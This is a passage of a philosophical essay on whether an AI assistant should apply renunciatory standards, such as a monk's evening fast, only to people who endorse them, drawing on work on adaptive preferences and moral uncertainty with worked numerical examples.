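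Watson admits that the account is hard to apply in practice, because it is difficult to tell from behaviour whether a person values something or only desires it. He also calls it something of a fiction that most people have a worked-out conception of the good. An assistant that expected a philosophical defence of the evening fast would find that many sincere monks couldn't give one.

### When the standard is the person's own

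Ronald Dworkin claimed that a life cannot be good for a person who does not endorse it. The proposal needs only the more modest idea that a person's endorsement should affect which standard an assistant applies. Even so, it matters where the endorsement came from, because even a considered judgment can be produced by other people's influence.

Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to fit what a person can get. His model is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. On a simple utilitarian view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. Renouncing a desire can look like the same kind of adjustment. Elster cites a remark by Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought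 the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism if the fox had reached it by seeing through his desire instead of by deceiving himself about the grapes.

Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, examines Elster's contrast between sour grapes and "character planning", in which a person knows their options are limited and deliberately shapes their desires to suit them. Elster thinks character planning is compatible with autonomy and sour grapes is not. Colburn agrees, but finds that Elster does not satisfactorily explain the difference.

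The suggestion that adaptive preferences form unconsciously doesn't set them apart, because most preferences form that way, including the ordinary desire for food at mealtimes, and nobody thinks those threaten autonomy. Another suggestion is that in character planning, a higher-order preference shapes the lower ones. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wants to have only obedient desires, and her reluctance gives way. She counts as having planned her own character by this test, yet Colburn argues that her higher-order desire may itself be adaptive, formed because her society offered so little to independent women. His argument also counts against using Frankfurt's hierarchy to measure endorsement, because oppression can shape second-order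 desires as easily as any others.

In Colburn's own view, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. Deciding for oneself has two conditions. The person must be disposed to judge the thing valuable if they reflect on it, although they need never have done so explicitly. A scientist who gives up a career as a pianist to look for a cure for cancer may never have compared the two as values, but she could explain her choice if asked. Likewise, a monk who has never put his reasons into words may still meet this condition. The judgment must also be independent, which for Colburn mainly means free of covert influence. A commitment has a covert explanation when the person doesn't know what really explains it, and that explanation would no longer be correct if they did.

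He borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people come out wanting ice cream. They would say they want it because it tastes good. If they then learn about the frames, they may find they have other reasons to want it, or they may disown the craving, but they can't go on sincerely wanting it simply because of the frames. The fox is in the same position, since he can't believe the grapes are sour while knowing he believes it only because they are out of reach.

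Colburn treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is sufficient. An assistant can still use this condition by telling the person what it suspects explains their commitment and seeing whether they remain committed.

Others defend at least some adaptive preferences as rational. Most people adjust their ambitions to what they can do, and a violinist who will never join an orchestra may come to love teaching. Her disappointment explains the change, but it doesn't make teaching less worthwhile. Defenders judge the preference by how she appraises it now. That seems correct about the violinist, but whatever shaped a preference can also shape the person's appraisal of it, and this is most likely where the pressure began early.

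### A monk, a daughter and a prisoner

Suppose the monk took the robe at thirty, after his business failed. The failure partly explains his choice, and a sceptic might call it sour grapes. We can find out by asking him about what he gave up. If he insists that money never made anyone happy and that restaurant food is disgusting, he sounds like the fox. If he says that he enjoyed both, still misses the food, and thinks the craving was making him miserable, he is denying the authority of the desire without misrepresenting its object. He also knows about the failed business and can explain why his reasons don't depend on it.

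In a footnote, Colburn describes someone who openly decides to change their character and then asks an expert in covert methods to do it. A novice who trusts a teacher to change him in ways he won't notice is in a similar position, so an assistant should look mainly at whether he chose the training knowingly.

A woman whose family taught her from childhood to want little is harder to assess. She eats after everyone else, asks for nothing, and says that contentment is a virtue, which her religion also teaches. Watson would ask whether she judges wanting little to be good or has merely absorbed the attitude. He describes people whose upbringing left them averse to divorce even though they no longer see any reason to stay married, and he denies that they value staying. But the woman does give a reason, one that many thoughtful people accept.

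Her family's teaching doesn't by itself disqualify her endorsement. She knows they taught her, so the influence isn't covert merely because it came early. It would be covert if she explained her contentment by saying she needs little, when the real explanation was that her brothers took what there was and she was punished for wanting more, and if her contentment could not survive her seeing this.

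In *Beyond History*, Weimer discusses a related test from John Christman, under which an attitude is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it came about. Weimer objects that the person's present state of mind determines their response, so the test can fail to rule out attitudes produced by mind control. It may also fail to rule out the woman's contentment, since her upbringing may have produced both that contentment and her satisfaction with how she came by it.

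Her answer is therefore evidence, but weaker evidence than the monk's. An assistant that gave it no weight would be dismissing her religion because of her family, while one that gave it full weight could continue the family's work, for instance by never mentioning a grant she could apply for. It would be better to tell her about the grant and let her refuse it.

The prisoner has the opposite problem, because nothing about his case is covert. He is serving twelve years, finds Epictetus in the prison library, and works to stop caring about the things he can't have. He will tell anyone that he became a Stoic because he is in prison. He does well on Colburn's test, but Colburn acknowledges David Zimmerman's worry about people who deliberately eliminate desires because their options have shrunk so drastically. Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation. In *Making Do* (2000), he raises a similar worry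 about Frankfurt's theory, which might imply that people can free themselves by resigning themselves to whatever they can't avoid.

The worry is reasonable, but the prisoner's endorsement may still be his own. Being in prison led him to read Epictetus, but he may have found the arguments good. Whether he would keep to them if he were released is relevant evidence, though neither he nor an assistant can be very confident of the answer.

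What Stoicism would have an assistant do for the prisoner is a separate question. Suppose the heating in his cell breaks down and an assistant can draft a complaint. He can complain about the cold and remain a Stoic if he is ready for the complaint to fail, just as Epictetus's student can order dinner "with reservation", accepting that it may not come. An assistant that treated his endorsement of Stoicism as a reason to drop the matter would be serving the prison's interests.

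### How a system might find out

A system can't infer endorsement from conduct alone, as the obedient novice shows, so it has to ask people questions or model how they think. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier worked with Mindermann on the limits of inferring preferences from behaviour, outlined one way to do this in a 2019 research agenda.

He proposed starting from people's small mental comparisons, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor, and recording how strongly they hold each one. A system would generalise these comparisons, put them on a common scale, and add them up into a single utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score. People also have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, such as the wish of someone afraid of flying not to be. These would raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about.

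Suppose the monk's desire for dinner has a weight of 8 and his desire to keep the fast has a weight of 5. His meta-preference against craving halves the weight on dinner to 4, so the fast wins by 5 to 4. If he feels his commitment less strongly tonight and the meta-preference removes only a quarter of the weight, dinner wins by 6 to 5. Armstrong intended this kind of result, since he thought that a weak meta-preference should not always overrule a strong desire. But the monk doesn't think that the rule binds him less on evenings when he feels it less. The scheme treats his endorsement as one more strength to measure, so it has the same problem as Frankfurt's account.

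Armstrong also saw that asking people about their preferences can create preferences they didn't have before, so he wanted to rely on brief hypothetical questions that would leave people in roughly their normal state of mind. He expected trouble at the end of the process too, because people tend to answer "no" when a machine tells them what they really prefer.

More recent work tries to record reasons as well as strengths. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise two common ways of representing what people care about. A preference ranking looks the same whether someone puts career before family from ambition or from social pressure. Free text, such as a list of principles, can contain slogans as easily as values and doesn't specify how the principles fit together. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which constrain what can count as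 a value without deciding which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews each participant about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what the participant would pay attention to in choosing a response, and records the criteria they value as ends, not merely as means. Participants then judge, for particular situations, whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another. The system combines these judgments into a graph and uses it to find the values that the group regards as wisest.

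Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging given how divisive the example is, but it measures whether people accepted a collective procedure. A participant could think the procedure fair even if the interview recorded her values badly, so the figure doesn't show that such interviews correctly identify what an individual endorses.

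The monk's tradition treats the evening fast largely as a means to ending craving. An interviewer that recorded only what he values for its own sake might include liberation but omit the fast, which he also endorses. An assistant helping him in the evening would need to know about the fast.

Another of their examples suggests the same thing. Some participants began with a response like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and on reflection spoke of giving the girl opportunities to consult trusted mentors and to connect the choice with her own faith. This is progress for someone who was repeating a slogan, but if someone believes that scripture binds her, the later answer leaves out that obligation. An interviewer for the proposal would have to ask her directly whether the rule would still hold on a day when she didn't want to keep it, and whether she wants an assistant to remind her of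 it then.

Interviews also bring back Armstrong's worry. Edelman and colleagues warn that over a long conversation, it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from the model's suggestions that they accepted. But a brief question may get only a first reaction, and endorsement is supposed to come from reflection. A designer could reduce this conflict by letting people reflect away from the assistant, with a teacher or a friend if they like, and having it ask again later in neutral words.

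### What should raise or lower a person's weight

An assistant should give a tradition more weight when there is evidence that the person understands what they give up by following it. A monk who can say what was good about dinner, and why he gives it up anyway, acknowledges the loss, unlike Aesop's fox, who called the grapes sour when he couldn't reach them. Reasons drawn from the tradition's own claims should count for more than reasons that mention only what the person couldn't have. A commitment should also gain weight if the person knows where it came from, has had real alternatives, and still holds it after hearing the least flattering explanation of it.

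An assistant should give a person's endorsement less weight when her reasons depend on a false picture of what she has given up, when she would be punished for leaving, or when the people who benefit from her modest wants speak for her. None of these conditions proves that the endorsement isn't her own, but an assistant that misjudges the endorsement in such a case makes an existing deprivation worse.

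Timing also matters because, as Watson notes, a desire can temporarily influence a person's judgment, so that its object seems worth pursuing, but only while the desire lasts. If the monk says at six, with a menu open, that the fast was a mistake, an assistant should give this less weight as a statement of his values than if he said it after breakfast. Grief or a stirring retreat can distort judgment in the other direction, so an assistant should be equally cautious about a vow made on the last night of such a retreat.

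Strong feeling, fluent argument and long membership should count for little by themselves as evidence that a person endorses a tradition. The executive feels strongly and the scholar could argue better than most monks, but neither endorses the tradition. Strict observance is better evidence, though the obedient novice also observes strictly without endorsing it.

Finally, an assistant should give weight only to the parts of a tradition that the person endorses. A lay Buddhist who fasts on observance days has accepted a restraint on those evenings, and a Catholic who admires poverty may want no advice about marriage. An assistant that knew only which tradition a person endorses would give weight to much that the person never accepted.

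## What a person-relative credence is, with a worked example

After an assistant judges how firmly someone endorses a tradition, it has to express that judgement as a number and use it to choose. The proposal calls the number a credence and lets it differ between people, so renunciation might get 0.9 for the monk and 0.05 for the householder. Whether this makes sense depends on what the number measures, and the assistant could still deny the householder dinner, depending on what it multiplies the number by.

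### What the number could measure

A credence of 0.9 in a desire-denying model ordinarily means that the assistant thinks the model is 90% likely to be true. If the model rests on a claim about everyone, such as the Buddha's claim that craving causes suffering, an assistant with one body of evidence can have only one credence in the model, whichever man it is ordering for.

The monk's endorsement can count as evidence for the claim, but then it changes the assistant's credence for both men. Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 0.3 and thinks that a thoughtful adult is twice as likely to take up renunciation if the claim is true as if it is false. Meeting the monk should then raise its credence to about 0.46 (0.6 divided by 1.3, by Bayes' rule), and it should use that credence for the householder as well.

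If the assistant serves each man by his own credence, as a defender might suggest, it needs a reason to defer to him. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book on how to act when unsure what morality requires, frames the problem around the credences of whoever is deciding. The monk's 0.9 would be the right number if he were ordering for himself, but here the assistant decides. His belief about craving doesn't give it a reason to use his credence instead of its own. Belief also seems the wrong thing to defer to, because the scholar, who wants his dinner, may have a higher credence in the doctrine than the monk without endorsing it.

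The number could instead be a credence that the model is true of this particular person. A doctor may be 90% confident that penicillin will harm a patient who got a rash last time and only 5% confident that it will harm the next patient. Both are real credences, and they differ because the patients differ. Credences about desire could differ in the same way if people differed in whatever makes it bad for them to get what they want. Perhaps years of training have left the monk with mild hunger and a strong distaste for breaking his fast, while the householder lies awake if he misses dinner. Or the relevant fact could be the undertaking itself. The assistant can be almost certain that an evening meal would break the monk's undertaking and that the householder has none to break.

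However, such facts don't always match what a person endorses. Another householder might eat compulsively every night, feel miserable afterwards and think renunciation is superstition. If misery caused by craving makes the model true of someone, the assistant should be more confident that it is true of him than of a contented monk. It would then refuse him dinner because of a tradition he rejects. A designer could prevent this by making endorsement one of the relevant facts, so that desire loses its authority only for people who accept that it has none. That works for monastic rules, but it would replace the general claims of the Buddha and the Stoics with more convenient ones.

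Finally, the number could be a weight of authority rather than a belief. On this reading, 0.9 means that the standard the monk has accepted should have nine tenths of the influence over decisions made for him. Similarly, a shareholder's 90% of the votes measures his voting power, not how likely he is to be right. The assistant can therefore use a single credence of 0.46 when either man asks whether craving causes suffering, and still use the weights of 0.9 and 0.05 when it orders dinner for them.

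The weights can follow endorsement as closely as the proposal requires only if they measure authority, but this makes them harder to check than credences. About nine in ten of the things someone believes with credence 0.9 should turn out to be true, and a bad record is a reason to distrust their credences. No record of outcomes could show that a weight of 0.9 gave too much authority, so such weights need a moral argument that endorsement should decide whose standard applies.

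### The rule, applied to an evening meal

For person *i*, the assistant chooses the option *a* with the highest total:

Score for *i* of *a* = Σ over models *M* of *w*ᵢ(*M*) × *V*_M,i(*a*)

Here *w*ᵢ(*M*) is the weight of desire model *M* for person *i*, and *V*_M,i(*a*) is that model's verdict on option *a* for that person. Each person's weights add up to 1.

The arithmetic is the same as in maximising expected choiceworthiness, the rule MacAskill and colleagues defend as their default. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and the weights in their rule are credences in moral theories. Their case for the rule draws on an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard advice is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. They think someone who doesn't know which values are right should do the same. A weight of authority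 isn't a probability, so the analogy doesn't support using the rule with weights of authority. Used that way, the rule resembles a vote with unequal shares, and a designer has to judge it largely by its results.

In the evening meal example, going without scores 0 on both models. The desire model gives the meal +4 because the man wants it, and the renouncing model gives it −6. For the monk, who has a weight of 0.9 on renunciation, the meal's total is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−6) = −5.0, so the assistant doesn't order it. For the householder, whose weight is 0.05, the total is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−6) = +3.5, so the assistant orders it. If the assistant used a common weight of 0.5, the total would be −1 for both, and the householder would go without dinner because of the monk's rule. Ordering and going without tie at a weight of 0.4, where 0.6 × 4 equals 0.4 × 6.

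The break-even weight rises with how much the person wants the food. If the desire score were +9 instead of +4, the break-even weight would be 0.6. Even the monk, with a weight of 0.9, would get his meal once the desire score passed +54. The monk would see this as backwards, because the rule would favor the meal on the nights when his craving is strongest. A designer who wants to respect his tradition should make the renouncing penalty grow with the craving.

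The rule can also go wrong when an assistant serves two people. Fixing each person's weights prevents an option from winning when it scores lower on every model, but only in decisions about one person. Suppose the householder mildly wants a second dessert, which scores +1 on the desire model and −6 on the renouncing model. His weighted total is +0.65, so he gets it. The monk badly wants a softer mattress, which scores +10 and −2, but his weighted total is −0.8, so he doesn't get it. If the assistant had bought the mattress instead of the dessert, the sum across both men would have been higher on both models, at 10 instead of 1 on the desire model and −2 instead of −6 on the renouncing model.

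If the weights were credences in the truth of the models, this would plainly be a mistake, because the assistant would have chosen worse whichever model was true. If they are weights of authority instead, a defender can refuse to add the two men's scores together. The −6 for the dessert is a loss by a standard the householder has hardly accepted, so avoiding it is a poor reason to overrule him so that the monk can have a mattress. That reply seems right, but only someone who has stopped treating the weights as beliefs can give it.

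### How the scores can defeat the weights

The results so far depend on the figure of −6, which is invented. Changing it, with the weights left alone, gives these totals for the meal:

| Renouncing model's score for the meal | Monk (weight 0.9) | Householder (weight 0.05) | Common weight (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −5.0 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| 0 | +0.4 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| −1000 | −899.6 | −46.2 | −498.0 |

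A score of 0 treats the monk's renunciation as indifference to hunger, so giving him the meal he has renounced comes out ahead by 0.4. It still comes out ahead at any weight below 1, so the designer has to correct the verdict itself by scoring the broken undertaking as a loss.

A score of −1000 harms the householder instead. At his weight of 0.05, it contributes −50, which far outweighs the 3.8 on the other side. Any penalty above 76 would outweigh it, because 0.05 × 76 = 3.8. Cutting his weight to 0.01 raises the limit only to 396. So a small weight does not secure non-imposition, the requirement that a desire-denying model not govern how the AI treats people who don't endorse it. A designer who took seriously the idea that craving keeps people suffering through many lifetimes might well think even −1000 too mild.

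MacAskill and colleagues call this the "fanaticism" problem and illustrate it with a man named Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. On that view the lie scores +9.99, which is ten for the lives saved minus 0.01 for the harm. His other 1% is in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong. If he represents this as a score of minus infinity, it doesn't matter how small his credence is, since 1% of minus infinity is still minus infinity. Doug must then let ten people die because of a view he thinks is almost certainly false. The householder is in a similar position, except that he might give no credence at all to the view that would deny him his dinner.

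### Why nobody can simply look up the right score

A tradition usually doesn't determine the right penalty. In a choice between a meal and no meal, the monk's tradition implies only that going without is better. With more options, it might also imply how the gaps between them compare, for instance that a feast is twice as far below fasting as a snack is. Scores that represent these comparisons form an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Their order and the ratios between their differences are meaningful, but the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. A theory with scores of 0, −3 and −6 is therefore the same theory after someone multiplies every score by 100.

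The assistant's sum does change, however, because only one of its two models has been multiplied. This makes the weights hard to interpret. A weight of 0.9 with a penalty of 6 leads to the same choice between meal and no meal, at every level of hunger, as a weight of 0.5 with a penalty of 54. In both cases the renouncing side counts 13.5 times as much as the desire side. Until somebody fixes the scale, we can predict almost nothing about what will happen at six o'clock from knowing that renunciation has a weight of 0.9 for the monk.

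Setting two theories' scores equal at a point where they agree can fail to give them a common scale, even when the theories are closely related. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Utilitarians count an extra year of good life equally whoever gets it. Prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, which one can model by taking the square root of each person's total years. Suppose Annie and Betty are the same age, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Both theories agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one. If they are 16, saving the second adds 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so setting the two equal makes one prioritarian unit worth nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the utilitarian figure is still 9, but the prioritarian figure falls to about 0.54, and the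 exchange rate nearly doubles.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to currencies. Two theories typically don't come with a non-arbitrary exchange rate between them. His example is the choice between maximising total and average well-being. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, the average view has almost no influence in most choices, since a small change in everyone's life adds up to an enormous change in the total. He thinks any other rate looks arbitrary too.

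The problem is probably worse for the two models of the evening meal. A designer looking for common ground might set the two scores equal for the relief of toothache, which a householder wants and a monk may accept. But the monk might accept treatment because pain disturbs his meditation, while the householder just wants the pain to stop. Setting the scores equal for the relief of grief instead could give a different rate, much as anchoring at different ages did for Annie and Betty.

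MacAskill and colleagues argue that people often make sensible comparisons between theories, as when someone says that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights than if they don't. On their account, a theory whose scores are all 100 times larger is a different theory, and each version gets its own credence. The renouncing models with scores of −6 and −1000 are then separate theories, and the assistant would have to divide the householder's 0.05 between them. Even if the comparison is meaningful, he would lose his dinner if the assistant put as little as 7.1% of that share, a total weight of about 0.0036, on the −1000 model.

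On the authority reading, the person may be a better source for the rate. An assistant could ask the monk whether illness, an insult to a host, or a whole night's lost sleep would justify breaking the fast. His answers would show how he trades one standard off against the other, which is all the sum requires. A householder who gives the fast no importance has no such rate to report, and it's hard to see what would entitle anyone to choose one for him.

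### Giving each model an equal say

If scores have no common unit, a designer can impose one. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a proposal from the philosopher Ted Lockhart, who would treat the best option in a choice as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Suppose options A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory. If we weight the raw scores by credence and add them, C wins with 50 to B's 49.5. After Lockhart's rescaling, the second theory's scores become 0, 9 and 10, and B wins with 9, while A and C get 5 each. B is close to the best on both theories, so the rescaled answer looks more reasonable.

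They reject Lockhart's version but keep the aim, which they call "equal say", that equally likely theories should have equal influence over what to do. They argue that the way to achieve this is to give every theory the same variance, the usual measure of how widely a set of scores spreads around its average. This is done by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

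For the evening meal, the desire scores of 0 and 4 have a standard deviation of 2, and dividing by it gives the meal a score of +2. The renouncing scores of 0 and −6 have a standard deviation of 3, which gives the meal −2. The monk's total is then −1.6 and the householder's is +1.8. If the penalty is 1000 instead of 6, the standard deviation is 500 and the meal still scores −2, so the householder's total favors the meal however severe the tradition is. Rescaling also moves the break-even weight from 0.4 to 0.5. It doesn't help the monk if someone has coded his tradition as indifferent, because two scores of 0 have no spread to rescale.

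This protection depends on rescaling each choice separately, so it is weaker than it looks. MacAskill and colleagues attribute most of the trouble with Lockhart's proposal to that practice, and also consider rescaling once over all possible decisions. Suppose an assistant does this for *n* options, and the renouncing model scores all of them 0 except the evening meal, which gets a negative score. After rescaling, the meal scores about −√*n*, whether the original penalty was 6 or 1000. If the desire score is still +2, the weighing goes against the householder's dinner once 0.05 × √*n* exceeds 1.9, which happens at a little over 1,440 options. An assistant might easily score that many in a month. A tradition that forbids few things would then have a great deal of influence over those few, even for people who barely accept it.

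Andrew Sepielli objected to Lockhart's case for giving theories equal influence, arguing that fairness is owed to people and one can't be unfair to a theory. The objection has less force if the weights stand for the authority of a person's own commitments, because an assistant that let an accident of scaling outweigh the monk's commitment would arguably be unfair to the monk. But this reasoning gives the assistant no reason to consider the renouncing model in decisions about the householder's dinner.

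### Following the favourite model

A designer could avoid all these comparisons by acting only on the model with the most weight, an approach philosophers call My Favourite Theory. The monk then fasts and the householder eats, whether the penalty is 6, 1000 or infinite. If the renouncing model treats hunger as indifferent, this rule at least stops the monk's remaining one-tenth weight on desire from deciding the outcome, but it leaves him with a tie between eating and fasting.

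The favourite-model rule does badly with people who are divided. Suppose a lay Buddhist has a weight of 0.49 on renunciation, and there is a third option, a warm drink that scores +3 on the desire model and 0 on the renouncing model. The weighted sum is −0.9 for the meal and +1.53 for the drink, so she gets the drink, which neither side of her much objects to. The favourite-model rule gives her the full meal, and if her weight on renunciation rose to 0.51, it would give her whatever the renouncing model ranked highest.

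The outcome also depends on how the designer divides the models. A desire-based model can count actual desires, informed desires, stable desires and so on, and each variant gives a different answer in some choices. If a designer splits the householder's 0.95 equally among 20 such variants, each gets 0.0475. The renouncing model, at 0.05, now has more weight than any other model, so he goes hungry although 95% of his weight favours dinner. Gustafsson replies to a similar objection that if the variants really belong together, there must be some principled way of grouping them, and the approach can use it. This is fair, but the designer still has to find that principle before the choice is made. My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing the option ranked best by models with the greatest total weight, would restore his dinner.

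Gustafsson, who earlier defended My Favourite Theory, now rejects it for a different reason. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, though she doesn't know which. If the argument favours the first theory, she will choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the first and 1 on the second. If it favours the second, she will face the same choice, except that the risky option will be worth 1 on the first theory and 5 on the second. She will take the risky option either way if she follows the theory she then favours.

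If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument favours it and she gets 5, and a 0.4 chance that she gets 1, so her expected score is 3.4. Her expected score is the same if the second theory is true. If she had planned to take the safe option both times, she would have got 4 whichever theory was true. So her policy is worse according to every theory she takes seriously, and this criticism only requires comparing scores within each theory. Gustafsson argues that the same problem affects variance normalisation and other methods that avoid comparing theories.

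Weights of authority have the same problem. A shift in authority isn't evidence that a model is true, so the woman's chance of getting 5 would be 0.5 instead of 0.6, and her expected value under either theory would fall to 3.

### Dividing the evenings

An assistant could give each model a share of something instead of letting one model win every time. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, written for the Happier Lives Institute, starts with a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours fighting climate change. Many people would think it reasonable for her to split the money 60 to 40, but maximising expected choiceworthiness generally sends all of it to one cause. For instance, if each theory rates its own cause five times as effective as the other, every dollar moved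 from climate to health raises expected choiceworthiness.

Lloyd reaches the 60–40 split by imagining each theory as an agent who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources proportional to the credence in that theory. The agents can spend their shares or trade. In one example, two agents with equal shares care most about different purchases at different times. Without a deal, each ends up with 750 units of value by its own measure. If each gives way on the purchase that matters less to it, both get 1,100.

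Dinner on a single evening can't be split between theories. For such choices, the Happier Lives Institute paper proposes a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. Without any trading, the monk would eat on about three evenings in thirty, and he won't regard three broken fasts a month as a fair compromise with his appetite. The householder would lose his dinner about once every 20 evenings.

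Trading could improve the monk's result. The imagined agent for his desires might trade its chance of an evening meal for better food before noon, when his rule allows him to eat, and he would then keep every fast. But the householder's agent for renunciation would also have something to trade, and the agent for his desires would have to give something up to keep dinners that were already his. That would be an imposition on him, just as losing the dinners by lottery would be.

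The approach removes the danger from extreme scores. Multiplying one theory's scores by 100 has no effect on its share, so a penalty of 1000 gives the renouncing model no more influence than a penalty of 6. Lloyd accepts this even where critics find it implausible. He denies that anyone can compare the units of different theories, so he thinks it is meaningless to say that one theory has 100 times as much at stake as another. If he is right, the weighted sum of +4 and −6 is also meaningless, and the designer should choose between shares and votes.

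### Bounding the stakes

A more direct remedy is to cap the scores. With a limit of 10 in either direction, the householder's −1000 becomes −10 and his total for the meal is 3.8 − 0.5 = +3.3. Any limit below 76 would keep that total positive. But if he wants a biscuit with a desire score of only +0.5, and the renouncing model gives it the minimum score of −10, the total is 0.475 − 0.5 = −0.025 and he doesn't get it. The cap protects his strong desires but not his weak ones, and most of the desires an assistant deals with are weak.

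The cap also has a drawback for the monk. He may think breaking his celibacy would be far worse than eating at night, but if both sit at −10, the assistant can't represent the difference. MacAskill and colleagues mention that theories with an upper and a lower limit also make decisions depend oddly on the past and lead to bizarre advice near the limit. For example, if the cap applied to the total of everything the monk had done, and he had already broken enough fasts to reach the lower limit, tonight's meal would not reduce his total any further under the renouncing model.

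Infinite penalties need some treatment of this kind. As they point out, anyone who gives some credence to the view that an option is infinitely wrong should probably also give some to the view that it is infinitely right, and the expected value is then undefined. They think uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, as with a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has solved it satisfactorily there either.

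They also suggest that an absolutist theory may only rank options, so that how much worse one is than another has no meaning. For theories like that they would use the Borda count. Suppose the desire model ranks the meal first, a warm drink second and nothing last, and the renouncing model reverses the order. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the householder's totals are 1.9 for the meal, 1.0 for the drink and 0.1 for nothing. The monk's are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. The meal wins for the householder and nothing wins for the monk, as one would hope. But this method ignores how much each man cares, so the assistant would treat the householder's passing fancy exactly as it treats his hunger.

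### A separate rule of non-imposition

Each of these remedies tries to make a small weight harmless. A designer could instead give the renouncing model a weight of 0 for people who don't endorse it. The householder's dinner then scores +4 whether the penalty is 6 or 1000. To handle an infinite penalty, the designer would have to leave the model out of the sum rather than multiply by 0, since 0 times minus infinity is undefined.

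A weight of 0 would be hard to defend if the weights were credences. MacAskill and colleagues object to giving a theory a credence of 0, since on the usual understanding this means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind, and absolutist theories have had serious defenders. The same objection could be made to giving the Buddha's account of craving a credence of 0. But an assistant can give the account no authority over the householder's dinner and still think it 46% likely to be true. Reading the weights as authority therefore allows a weight of 0, which is the only one that reliably protects him.

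When the assistant can only estimate a person's endorsement, applying the rule seems to require a threshold. Suppose it ignores any desire-denying model with an estimated weight below 0.2. Someone at 0.19 then gets dinner whatever the penalty. Someone at 0.21 gets dinner if the penalty is 6, which gives a total of +1.9, but not if it is 1000, which gives −206.8. With scores that extreme, a difference of 0.02 in a rough estimate decides whether the person gets dinner. The rule therefore works best with some limit or rescaling for people who partly endorse a tradition, and it doesn't correct a monk's model that scores his meal at 0.

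A critic may also ask why this rule should be exempt from uncertainty when everything else is subject to it. A designer who is unsure whether desire has authority could be just as unsure whether non-imposition is right, and might give it a weight of 0.8 in the sum. An extreme enough penalty would then outweigh the rule, as it outweighed the householder's dinner. The rule works only if it is kept out of the sum, and whoever keeps it out is taking a moral position that the arithmetic can't justify.

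Some small weights come from ordinary ignorance. The assistant may give the householder 0.05 because there is one chance in 20 that he is a lay Buddhist keeping an observance day. This is a real credence about a fact that he knows, so asking him whether he is fasting tonight is simpler and better than multiplying the credence by a penalty.

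## Arguments for and against limiting renunciation to those who endorse it

If a person-relative weight measures authority, a designer needs a moral argument for letting endorsement set it. The most developed argument comes from research on well-being policy, where philosophers ask what a government may count as good for citizens who disagree about the good life. In 2015, Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed "pragmatic subjectivism", the view that a government trying to improve people's lives should promote what those people see as good for them, whichever theory of well-being is true. It would promote pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle.

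### The argument from respect

Applied to the monk and the householder, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who acts to promote a person's good should be able to justify the action from that person's own point of view.
2. A justification that relies on an account of well-being the person rejects doesn't meet this condition, even if the account is true.
3. So an assistant should judge what is good for a person by that person's own standard.
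4. By the monk's standard, satisfying his craving for dinner is not a reason to order it. By the householder's standard, it is.
5. So renunciation should count against the monk's dinner and not against the householder's.

Haybron and Tiberius argue that governments should follow something close to the first three steps. Hersch explains in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that they want policy to follow people's "personal welfare values", the values people hold about their own welfare. These are more robust than preferences and exclude values that concern only other people.

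Haybron and Tiberius argue that satisfying desires is not neutral, although it can look that way, which is why the fourth step matters. If a person firmly rejects one of his desires, a policy that counts it anyway applies an outside standard to him. An assistant does this when it orders the monk's dinner because he craves it, just as it would if it withheld the householder's dinner on the grounds that craving is bad.

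They apply the same reasoning to adults who refuse life-saving treatment on religious grounds. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die for a belief her doctors think is false, but doctors still accept a competent adult's refusal. The monk risks far less by going without dinner. But the Witness is refusing something other people want to do to her, and her refusal follows the standard she accepts, whereas the monk, on a bad evening, is asking for food that his own standard forbids.

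### When an assistant acts instead of a government

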